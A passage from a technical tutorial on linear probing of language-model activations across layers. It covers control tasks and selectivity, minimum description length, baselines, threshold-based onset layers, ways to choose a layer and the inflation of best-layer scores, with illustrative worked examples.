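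Llama's score among cases where it gave in rose from 0.03 to 0.25 when Ni and Zou hid the model's own earlier answer from the conversation, so the low score may not mean that the model had dropped its original reasoning. An earlier version of their study failed a more basic check, in which they tried to read the model's preferred answer to a multiple-choice question while it followed an instruction to report a particular letter. At the layer they had fixed in advance, the lens ranked the preferred letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases where they knew the two letters differed. They concluded that this readout couldn't detect a hidden disagreement and stopped treating its low scores as a sign that the model had been persuaded.

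## Scoring all layers by the same standard

Training a new probe at every layer solves the problem of changing coordinates, but each score then depends on a separate fit. Two layers' scores can differ because of their activations, or because of how the researcher trained and scored the probes. Comparing the layers requires using the same procedure for all of them and letting only the fitted parameters vary.

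### What to hold fixed and what to refit

| Hold fixed at every layer | Reason |
|---|---|
| Examples and labels | One layer could otherwise get easier examples |
| Training, validation and test split | Researchers can then compare layers example by example |
| Probe family | A more flexible probe can read more from the same activations |
| Preprocessing rule | Standardizing only some layers makes their probes easier to train |
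| Tuning budget | A layer with more penalty values to try has more chances of a good fit |
| Metric | Different metrics can rank the same layers differently |
| Baselines | An AUROC of 0.75 is impressive next to 0.50 and unimpressive next to 0.76 |
| Success threshold | A threshold chosen after seeing the scores can move the "first" successful layer a long way |

The examples include any text around the word or statement of interest. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) probed ten transformers for 58 properties of words, such as frequency and emotional tone. Scores varied more across layers and peaked at later layers when each word was presented alone than when it was presented in a sentence.

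Sharing a test set also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the probes at two layers have accuracies of 0.59 and 0.62, each on 200 statements. With separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.049. If both probes are tested on the same 200 statements and disagree on 30 of them, the standard error falls to 0.027.

The probes for all layers need the same training set, and it has to be large enough. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, varied the number of training tokens for a probe on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small language model. With fewer than 450 tokens per dimension of the residual stream, the score was close to the level he treats as no signal. Above 600 tokens per dimension, it rose to a normal value. The low scores barely changed between random seeds, so comparing seeds would not have revealed that they were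 too low.

Three things have to change with the layer:

- **The weights.** The label may lie along a different direction at each layer, and old weights would test whether the direction had stayed the same.
- **The penalty strength.** Activations usually grow with depth, so a single value would restrict the early probes more than the late ones. The list of values to try stays the same, but each layer's validation data picks the winner. If the winner is at the end of the list, the researcher should extend the list for every layer.
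- **The standardization statistics.** Each dimension has its own mean and standard deviation at each layer, and statistics from another layer could leave a few dimensions dominant. They should come from the training examples alone.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Even if every layer is probed in the same way, researchers must still choose which score to compare. The best-known alternative to plain accuracy comes from Hewitt and Liang, who worried that a part-of-speech probe might identify each word and recall its memorized usual tag, without using any grammatical information the model had computed.

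To measure this, they built a control task. For every word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 tags at random and gave it to all occurrences of that word. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real labels}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested this on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and uses recurrent layers instead of attention. It has an embedding layer followed by two layers that add context. The table shows linear probe results in percent. The last row is a baseline in which an untrained network processes ELMo's embeddings.

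| Activations | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contextual layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second contextual layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first layer has higher accuracy, but the second has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the first layer's probe uses it to gain accuracy. The comparison with the untrained network supports this explanation. The second layer's probe has much less access to word identity than the untrained network's probe, so it must get more of its accuracy from something the model learned. Accuracy alone would hide this difference, because the second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, which looks almost like a null result.

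The second layer's higher selectivity doesn't mean it is the better place to read parts of speech, because selectivity can rise just because words are harder to identify, without grammar being represented any better. The second layer also wasn't always more selective. Hewitt and Liang describe its advantage as consistent across probes and tasks, but when they used a simple probe to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, selectivity was 6.7 at the first layer and 6.2 at the second.

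Selectivity also depends heavily on the probe. At the first layer, adding a 1,000-unit hidden layer to the probe raised part-of-speech accuracy from 97.2 to 97.3 percent but cut selectivity from 26.0 to 4.5. Comparing a linear probe at one layer with a nonlinear probe at another would show very little about the layers.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48 percent accuracy on the random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection is a good one because activations that encode which word is present also encode any fixed function of that word, including a random one. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily it can read word identity from the layer.

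Researchers still report selectivity, but they often compute it with shuffled labels instead of a control task, which changes what it measures. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova et al., 2021) describes Probe-Ably, a toolkit that assigns a random label to each example unless the user supplies a control task. No probe can predict random labels on new examples better than chance, so the control score should be at chance at every layer. Subtracting it leaves the ranking of the layers essentially unchanged.

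Tikhomirova and Wulff also use shuffled labels, and in their study this did change the ranking. Their score is $R^2$, the share of label variance the probe explains on held-out words, which is negative when the probe does worse than always guessing the mean. Scores with shuffled labels ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, and they subtracted these from the scores on the real labels to get selectivity. In the encoder models, such as BERT, the last fifth of the layers contained the best layer in 29.66 percent of cases by plain $R^2$ and in only 7.41 percent by selectivity.

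Since the two measures differ only by the shuffled score, the late layers must have lost their lead because their probes overfitted shuffled labels less. Less overfitting isn't a good reason to rank them lower. A strong enough penalty would have pushed the shuffled scores close to zero, but the penalties in the study ran only from 1,000 to 10,000. Plain $R^2$ seems the better basis for ranking here. The choice of measure hardly matters in the decoder models, which resemble GPT, because the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in less than 1 percent of cases by either measure.

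For truth probes, a control task in the original sense might assign each city a random label, use that label for every statement about the city, and include each city in both the training and the test data. A probe's accuracy on this task would show how much a truth probe could gain by recognizing cities.

### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov prefer to measure description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels when the sender and receiver both already have the activations. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, a short message is enough.

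The easier of their two methods is the online code. Alice and Bob agree on a probe, a training procedure and a division of the $n$ examples into blocks that end at $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without compression, which takes $\log_2K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total length is

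$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid h_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. Each term in the sum is the probe's cross-entropy, in bits, on an example it hasn't yet trained on.

This example uses 100 statements with balanced labels, split into blocks that end at statements 10, 20, 40 and 100. The first ten labels take 10 bits to encode at any layer. The table shows the bits for the remaining labels at two invented layers.

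| Probe trained on | Labels to send | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 statements | 10 | 5 bits | 10 bits |
| 20 statements | 20 | 6 bits | 16 bits |
| 40 statements | 60 | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| Total, with the first ten labels | 100 | 33 bits | 48 bits |

Layer A has the shorter code because its probe needed fewer examples to find the pattern. After 40 statements, the two probes predict equally well, at 0.2 bits per label, so a researcher who compared only the final probes would call the layers equal.

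Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. They measured code length in thousands of bits (kbits). The selectivity column is the difference between their two accuracies.

| Layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Code for real labels | Code for control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
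| First contextual layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

Description length ranks the first layer best, as accuracy does but selectivity does not. It is also more stable than accuracy. The first layer led in accuracy by 97.48 to 97.31 percent with one random seed, but the second led by 97.48 to 97.38 percent with another. Description length ranked the layers in the same order for all five seeds.

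In the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This is possible because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on context. But the code for the random tags was 75 percent longer, since the probe had to learn them word by word.

Code length still measures how easily a particular probe learns the task under a particular training procedure. If massive activations slow training at one layer, its code will be longer even when a fully trained probe would do as well there as at other layers. The blocks, the order of the examples and the optimizer therefore have to be the same at every layer, and the activations have to be standardized first, as usual.

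The online code trains the same kind of probe repeatedly. With Voita and Titov's blocks, each layer takes ten fits, which require little compute for linear probes on saved activations. Selectivity seems to be more widely used, perhaps because it takes only one extra fit. Ferreira and colleagues built selectivity into their toolkit and mention description length as a possible extension. Reblitz-Richardson cites both measures as responses to the weaknesses of accuracy, but uses noise tolerance in his study. The online code is most useful when the accuracies of several layers are too close to tell apart.

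### Embedding, text-only and shuffled-label baselines

A probe on the embedding layer shows how much of a score was available before the model computed anything. This baseline works well for labels of individual words, as in the ELMo experiments. It is misleading at the final token when every statement ends in a period, because the probe gets only the period's embedding and scores at chance even if the statement's words predict the label. Averaging the embeddings over all positions gives a fairer baseline.

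An untrained network adds context to the embeddings without adding anything learned. In a second experiment, on other text, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy was 91.3 percent for the embeddings, 95.7 percent for the random network and 97.8 percent for the first trained layer. So about two-thirds of the first trained layer's improvement over the embeddings came from mixing in context at random.

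A text-only classifier sets the same baseline for every layer, so it can't change their ranking, but it can change which layers count as successes. On Reblitz-Richardson's pairs of morally loaded and neutral sentences, his probes had an average accuracy of about 0.95. A classifier that used only word counts, weighted by rarity, reached 0.86, so most of the probes' margin over chance was available from the vocabulary alone.

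To measure how much scores vary by chance, the researcher shuffles the training labels and reruns the whole procedure several times at each layer. Carmichael did this ten times for one layer of Pythia 1.4B, using a correlation for which chance is zero, and got scores from −0.059 to 0.051. The real labels gave 0.106, which is low but outside that range. If he had assumed that chance was exactly zero, he would have had to treat 0.05 as a signal too.

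### The model's own output as a baseline

The remaining baseline is how well the label can be predicted from the model's output alone. A probe may predict a label well because the label is related to the text the model is about to produce, in which case reading the model's activations adds little.

Carmichael studied probes that predict a model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. To isolate the part of the loss that the model's confidence doesn't predict, he used linear regression to predict the loss from two controls, the model's highest next-token probability and the norm of the residual stream. He then labeled each token by whether its actual loss was above this prediction. For the final score, he converted the probe's outputs, the losses and both controls to ranks, removed what the controls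 could predict linearly from the outputs and losses, and correlated the remainders.

In GPT-2 small, these controls reduced the correlation between probe scores and loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, they removed an average of 60.3 percent of the correlation, with a range from 43.8 to 75.8 percent. Carmichael concludes that most of the raw signal is output confidence. The direction of this result is convincing, though the percentage drop in correlation doesn't measure the percentage drop in information.

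Stricter controls lowered the correlation further. Adding the entropy of the output distribution as a control reduced GPT-2's correlation to 0.211. In a separate test at layer 8 of 12, Carmichael added the predictions of a small neural network trained on the last layer's activations, and a correlation of 0.099 remained. The small network may have been too weak to remove the rest, but in a larger model, making that network eight times wider barely changed the result.

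His layer comparisons break one of the rules above because the probes did not all have the same task. He computed new labels at each layer, since the norm of the stream differs by layer. The effect is probably small in GPT-2, where adding the norm as a control left the correlation at 0.289.

The controlled scores also differed greatly between models. In the Pythia family, three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10 at their best layers, while six other models scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether the signal survives training. But all three low scores come from one combination of layer and head counts, so it is hard to tell which feature of that design matters.

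Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared a probe, the model's output and the text. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of a logical argument and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the other half each differed from a correct conclusion by one change in meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

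The arguments had 30 different logical structures. The researchers held out each structure in turn, trained a linear probe on the other 29, and tested it on the one held out. They chose the layer within each training set, which avoids the bias of picking the best layer on the test data. The output baseline was the margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO.

| Source | AUROC |
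|---|---|
| Model's answer | 0.500 |
| General-purpose text encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
| Model's YES–NO margin | 0.887 |
| Probe, layer 18 | 0.964 |

Most of the knowledge the probe seems to reveal beyond the model's answer was already in the output scores. The margin was higher for valid conclusions, though it favored YES even for invalid ones. Choosing a new cutoff for the margin raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without using the activations. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was 0.989 and the margin's was 0.980.

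The baseline also affects how one interprets the layer profile. The probe's AUROC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and had leveled off at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16. In between, it exceeded chance well before it exceeded 0.759, the AUROC available from word overlap. Only layers above 0.759 show that the probe uses more than word overlap. Even that threshold may be too low, because a probe still reached 0.817 when the model saw the conclusion without its premises. A conclusion-only baseline is computed from the model's activations, so it can vary with depth and needs its own layer sweep.

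The visible features of the answer were an even stronger baseline when the models wrote their own conclusions. Villuri and colleagues used two large language models to judge whether these conclusions were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier using ten features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. The model's mistakes were often fragments or half-conclusions, which are easy to recognize from the text alone. Adding the activations to the visible features didn't help.

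A probe with thousands of weights can do worse than a small classifier simply because it has more weights to fit from the same examples, so this result doesn't show that the activations contain less information than the ten features. As Villuri and colleagues say, it does show that this kind of experiment can't establish hidden knowledge, since the visible answer is enough to explain the probe's success.

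### When every layer scores close to 100 percent

None of these baselines helps much to rank layers that have all reached the ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson found that his probes on OLMo-2 1B averaged 0.942 across the 16 layers after 4,000 training steps and 0.953 after 36,000. He calls this saturation and proposes his noise test, which he calls fragility, as an alternative. The critical noise at layer $\ell$ is

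$$\sigma^*_\ell=\min\big\{\sigma\in\mathcal S:\ A(f_\ell,\,h_\ell+\varepsilon)<0.6\big\},\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the probe $f_\ell$ on the noisy test activations and $\mathcal S$ is a list of noise levels, in most of his tests 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.

For a linear probe, the critical noise level measures distance from the decision boundary. An example on the correct side at distance $d$ stays there with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose all examples at one layer are at distance 1 and all those at another are at distance 4. Without noise, both layers have an accuracy of 100 percent. Their accuracies drop below 0.6 when $\sigma$ reaches about 4 and 16, so their critical noise levels on the list are 10 and 30. The list is coarse, so a layer with all its examples at distance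 2.5 would also get 10.

Some models differed in fragility but barely in accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of an early OLMo-2 1B checkpoint on three kinds of text: stories with a moral, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and ordinary nonfiction. The best layers had accuracies of 0.740, 0.750 and 0.750, respectively, and the average critical noise was 7.38, 5.63 and 6.94. A later analysis used exact noise levels and corrected for the size of the activations. The model trained on repeated statements was still the most fragile, but the 95 percent interval for its difference from the story-trained model was 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

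It is less useful for ranking layers. After correction for activation size, even the order of early, middle and late layers did not hold at 8 of 37 checkpoints.

Reblitz-Richardson's harder dataset worked better. It contains pairs in which no single word is strongly moral, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. The text-only classifier scored only 0.63 on these pairs, while the probes averaged about 0.77 across layers. The most accurate probes settled at layers 8 to 10 of 16. The easy pairs had hidden this pattern because vocabulary was enough for a high score at any depth. When all layers score near the maximum, making the examples harder is usually a better first step than changing the metric, though description length can help if no harder examples are available.

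### First layer above a threshold

Researchers often reduce a layer sweep to one number, the first layer whose score passes some threshold. Reblitz-Richardson's "onset layer", for example, is the first with an accuracy of at least 0.6. On his easier pairs, probes averaged 0.586 on the model before any training, and the text-only score was 0.86, so reaching 0.6 is weak evidence that a layer represents anything about morality.

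Thresholds don't always carry over between models either. Carmichael treats correlations up to 0.15 as no detectable signal. A probe with random weights scored near zero in most of his models but 0.213 in Gemma 3 1B, so by the 0.15 threshold alone it would have counted as a success. A trained probe in the same model still did much better, at 0.388.

Even a sensible threshold can mislead when scores rise slowly across layers. The table shows invented results for a 32-layer model, probed at every fourth layer with 200 test statements.

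| Layer | Accuracy | At least 0.58? | At least 0.60? | At least 0.62? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | No | No | No |
| 8 | 0.59 | **Yes** | No | No |
| 12 | 0.60 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| 16 | 0.61 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 | 0.62 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| 24 | 0.62 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 28 | 0.61 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | No |

Raising the threshold from 0.58 to 0.62 moves the onset from layer 8, a quarter of the way through the model, to layer 20, well past the middle. At 0.63 there is no onset. The probe at layer 20 classifies only six more of the 200 statements correctly than the probe at layer 8. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.035, so a second test set could easily reverse their order.

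Tikhomirova and Wulff also report a center of mass, which is the average relative depth of all layers, weighted by how far each layer's score exceeds the lowest score. In the table, the center of mass is 0.64. If the probe at layer 8 classified two more statements correctly, the onset at a threshold of 0.60 would move from layer 12 to layer 8, while the center of mass would fall only to 0.63. But the center of mass describes where high scores are concentrated, not where a label first becomes readable, so it can't replace the onset layer. To estimate the onset, it is better to plot all the scores with their uncertainty and baselines and to give a range of layers. The invented results can only place the onset somewhere in the first two-thirds of the model, if there is one at all.

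## Choosing which layer to probe

The last layer is rarely the best one to probe in a language model, although it is the usual default.

### Where probes usually do best

In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues used each layer's activations as text embeddings for 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. They tested BERT, the GPT-style models Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which uses recurrence instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points.

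The size of an earlier layer's improvement over the last layer is better evidence than the number of tasks that show an improvement. If all 24 layers of a model were equally good, random variation would still put at least one earlier layer ahead of the last one in about 23 tasks out of 24.

Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Four of the five vision transformers they tested improved steadily up to the last layer. The exception was AIM, which learns to predict image patches in order. But autoregression can't be the whole explanation, because BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, also did better at intermediate layers.

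The match between the task and the training data also seems to matter. Odonnat and colleagues found that intermediate layers outperformed the last one, particularly on Quickdraw drawings, even in the types of vision model that had improved steadily with depth in the earlier study. When they trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer came earlier as the corruption got worse. After they fine-tuned a model on the probed dataset, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. This fits Alain and Bengio's explanation that the last layer is best for the labels a network has learned to predict.

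In a separate experiment on language models, Odonnat and colleagues varied both the module and the layer. They used nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. They ran more than 54,000 probe evaluations, covering about 250 read points per model on each task.

In eight of the nine models, the best read point was the normalized input to a feedforward module. The residual stream at the end of a layer was never the best. The best depth was around 70 percent in the Qwen3 models and near 50 percent in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. The researchers therefore proposed reading the normalized input at 60 percent depth in every model, which is the nineteenth layer of a 32-layer model. The last three columns of the table show gains over the final-layer residual stream, in percentage points.

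| Model | Accuracy at the final layer (%) | Residual stream at 60% depth | Normalized input at 60% depth | Best of all read points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
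| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

The normalized input at 60 percent depth gained 2.44 points on average and recovered 86 percent of the best possible gain. The residual stream at the same depth gained only about 0.5 points. Even with the best layer for each model, the residual stream recovered 39 percent of the possible gain.

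The 2.44-point gain comes from changing both the layer and the module, so it doesn't measure the benefit of moving to the middle of the network alone. Most of the gain came from making the two changes together. In eight of the nine models, changing only the module, by using the best one at the final layer, gained no more than changing only the layer, by using the best one in the residual stream.

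The 60 percent figure also comes from the same models and tasks that Odonnat and colleagues used to evaluate it. Choosing the depth on eight models and testing it on the ninth would have been fairer, though the result would probably have been similar, since the best depths all fell between about 50 and 70 percent. The rule isn't reliable for a single task. It failed to improve on the final layer in 48 of the 216 model-task pairs.

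A location can be good for reading classification features even if the model computes nothing there. Odonnat and colleagues say they are looking for useful features, not trying to reverse-engineer the model. Normalization can't add information, so the higher scores must come from a format that suits the probe better, perhaps because a few very long token vectors no longer dominate the average over tokens.

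### Why no depth suits every property

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for each word's lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Linear probes predicted the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy fell with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. Accuracy for inflection stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly every depth. A researcher probing only late layers could therefore get a good result for tense and a poor one for the lemma.

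In the late layers, small neural networks lost less accuracy on the lemma than linear probes did. At least part of the linear probes' decline therefore comes from a change in how the information is encoded, and the late layers contain more information about the word than a linear probe can extract.

Properties of the model's answer can become readable at much later layers. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct prompts such as "Calculate: 123+456 = " and read the final prompt token at each of the 32 layers.

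| What the researcher read | Layers where it became clear |
|---|---|
| Form of the problem ($a+b$, $b+a$ or $a+a$), four-digit numbers | About 14 |
| Whether each column produces a carry | About 19 |
| Which of ten neighboring sums is correct | About 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | After 28 |
| Correct answer token ranked first by the logit lens | 23 to 31 |

At 60 percent depth, a researcher would find the carries but could easily miss the digits. The depth at which a probe succeeds also depends on the dataset. When the possible sums are 500 to 509, the last digit alone determines which sum is correct, so the probe for neighboring sums is a last-digit probe over a narrow range. It succeeds about ten layers before the digit probe that must work for every three-digit sum. Yan interprets the late success of the digit probes as a separate stage of numerical abstraction, but it may instead show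 when the digit takes a form that one linear probe can read across all sums.

The best depth can also change with model size. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". At the end of each prompt, they probed for the requested letter, testing the probe on words that were not in its training data.

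In every model, the letter was already fairly readable at about 10 percent depth. Accuracy averaged 0.75 in the first quarter of the network and didn't vary with model size. It rose again past the middle, much more in larger models. To isolate the effect of asking the question, Acharya and colleagues subtracted the accuracy on a sentence that contained the word but no question. This difference grew with model size in late layers but not in early ones.

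Two models may be at different stages of a task at the same relative depth. A researcher who probed every model at 10 percent depth because it worked in a small one would have concluded that larger models represent the answer no better. Probing at a late depth chosen for a large model would have put a small model at a disadvantage.

### Ways to choose a layer

The main methods for choosing a layer have different requirements, and a null result covers more layers with some methods than with others. The result always applies only to the token position and module that the researcher probed.

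| Method | What it requires | Layers a null result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | A depth from earlier work and one probe | One |
| Full sweep | One probe per layer | All, separately |
| Activation patching | Pairs of prompts and an answer that depends on the property | The layers chosen for probing |
| Geometric score | Unlabeled activations and one probe | One |
| Combined-layer probe | One large probe and many examples | All, together |

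A fixed depth makes sense when earlier work has found it suitable for the same property in a similar model. Fixing the depth in advance also prevents choosing the layer with the best result afterwards. For a new property, probing every layer is the better default, because a single run of the model produces the activations of all layers. Saving the final-token vectors of 2,000 statements from a model with 40 layers and 4,096 dimensions takes about 1.3 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. If that is too much, probing every third or fourth layer is safer than guessing a single layer.

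**Activation patching** finds layers to probe by changing the model's computation. The researcher asks the model to judge a true statement and a false one that differ in a single word, and saves the activations from both runs. They then run the false statement again, swap in one vector from the true statement's run, and measure how far the answer moves from "false" toward "true". Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the answer depends on the difference between the statements.

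Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose which activations to probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. The effect was concentrated in a few groups of activations, and they took the activations for their probes from the group at the punctuation that ends the statement. Patching supports this choice better than a high probe score alone would, because it shows that changing those activations changes the model's answers.

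Patching can also mislead a researcher looking for a representation of truth. In an early layer, swapping the vector at the word that differs will change the answer because it replaces the word. At the end of the statement, patching may stop having an effect once later positions have copied the information, even though a probe could still read it there. Patching also won't detect a representation of truth that the model doesn't use when answering.

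**Label-free geometric scores** are meant to identify a good layer from the shape of its activations. Skean and colleagues found that several of these scores were strongly associated with task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. One of the best scores was based on how sharply the path of activations turns from one token to the next.

The Stable Geometry Index of Batra and colleagues turns this idea into a rule for choosing a layer. It adds four terms:

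$$G_\ell=R_\ell+C_\ell+S_\ell+P_\ell.$$

$R_\ell$ is high when a power law fits the layer's singular values poorly. $C_\ell$ rewards a high effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the activations use. With singular values $\sigma_i$, the effective rank is

$$e=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\pi_i\log\pi_i\Big),\qquad \pi_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j},$$

so it equals $k$ when $k$ directions have equal singular values and the rest have none. $S_\ell$ rewards a low condition number and a high local dimension, estimated from the distances between neighboring points. $P_\ell$ is a mild preference for layers near 80 percent depth. The rule rescales each term relative to the model's other layers and picks the layer with the highest total.

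Batra and colleagues tested the index on 383 combinations of an encoder, a dataset and a way of reading the tokens. The models in their main study had only 66 to 581 million parameters.

| Method | Gain over the last layer (points) | Chose the best layer | Chose one of the best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 28.5% | 51.7% |
| Effective rank alone | 0.45 | 23.8% | 42.8% |
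| Last layer | 0.00 | 23.5% | 38.9% |
| Entropy alone | −0.29 | 19.8% | 39.7% |
| Best layer, chosen with test scores | 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

The index is an improvement over using the last layer, but its pick still falls outside the top three almost half the time. Any index computed from activations alone also can't account for which label is being probed. If a researcher probes the same 1,000 statements for truth and for the first letter of each subject, the index picks the same layer for both, even if one label is readable early and the other late. A researcher who has labels to train a probe can use some of them to choose the layer, so the index is most useful for narrowing the search when labels are scarce.

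**Combined-layer probes** avoid choosing a layer at all. The most direct version joins the activations of every layer into one long vector and predicts the label from

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b.$$

A combined probe reduces to a single-layer probe when all but one of its layer weights $w_\ell$ are zero, so the best combined probe is at least as good as the best single-layer one. A combined probe can also use the difference $h_{20}-h_{19}$, which is what layer 20 added to the residual stream.

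In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained such probes to predict how many tokens remain in a model's response. On Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to grade-school math problems, the predictions were off by 36.6 tokens on average, compared with 70.2 for the best constant guess and 44.0 for estimating the total length at the end of the prompt and then counting down.

In Qwen3-4B, on the same kind of problem, the error of single-layer probes was high in early layers, fell through the middle of the network and leveled off in the upper third. A probe that combined layers had a lower error than any single-layer probe. The comparison covered one model and one dataset, so it's unclear how often combining layers helps.

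The combined probe needs a lot of data because it has a weight for every dimension of every layer. For Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 2,560 dimensions, that makes 94,720 weights including the embeddings. Merzouk and colleagues could train on every token of thousands of solutions. With only 444 examples, the probe would have more than 200 weights per example, and a null result could easily be due to overfitting.

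A smaller alternative, used with ELMo, learns one mixing weight per layer and probes the weighted sum of the activations. On a comparable subset of their tests, Batra and colleagues found that this mixture did 1.41 points worse than the Stable Geometry Index, even though the mixture used labels and the index did not. This may be because the mixture applies the same probe direction to every layer, which works poorly if the label's direction changes with depth.

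A combined probe can show that a property is readable somewhere in the model, but not at which layer. Merzouk and colleagues wanted to change the length of Llama's answers by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream, so they had to split the probe's weights by layer and try three layers. At layer 24, the average answer length changed smoothly between 155 and 283 tokens as they varied the strength of the intervention, compared with 227 tokens without it. At layers 8 and 16, the effect was erratic.

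### How choosing the best layer inflates its score

If a researcher probes every layer and reports the highest test score, that score will tend to be too high, because the layer was selected partly for its good luck on the test set. The amount by which the score exceeds the same layer's score on new data is called selection optimism.

The effect is largest when no layer carries any signal. Suppose a probe's output is unrelated to the label and the test set has $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative examples. Its AUROC then averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

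$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}.$$

For 100 positives and 100 negatives, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{201/120{,}000}\approx0.041$. A single probe with no signal would score above 0.567 only 5 percent of the time. The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 40 independent null layers averages $0.5+2.16\times0.041\approx0.59$. The chance that at least one of them exceeds 0.567 is $1-0.95^{40}$, or 87 percent.

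The table gives the expected best AUROC when nothing is readable anywhere. The figures use a normal approximation and assume independent read points.

| Read points tried | 20 examples per class | 100 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 250 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Any choice made using the test scores, such as token position, module or penalty strength, adds to the number of read points tried. This number also matters when comparing models, because probing every layer gives a 48-layer model twice as many attempts as a 24-layer one. Acharya and colleagues had this problem in preliminary runs that probed every fourth layer, so they switched to 12 evenly spaced layers in every model.

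Real layers aren't independent. The activations at layer 21 are those at layer 20 plus two updates, and both probes are tested on the same examples. If a few oddly labeled statements happen to favor the probe at layer 20, they will probably favor the one at layer 21 too. Forty similar scores therefore give fewer chances of a lucky result than forty independent ones would.

Suppose the scores of any two null layers have correlation $\rho$. Each score's deviation from 0.5 is then the sum of a part that all layers share and an independent part, which makes up $1-\rho$ of the variance. Only the independent part raises the best layer's expected score above 0.5, so the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho=0.9$, the best of 40 layers averages 0.53, instead of 0.59 with independent layers.

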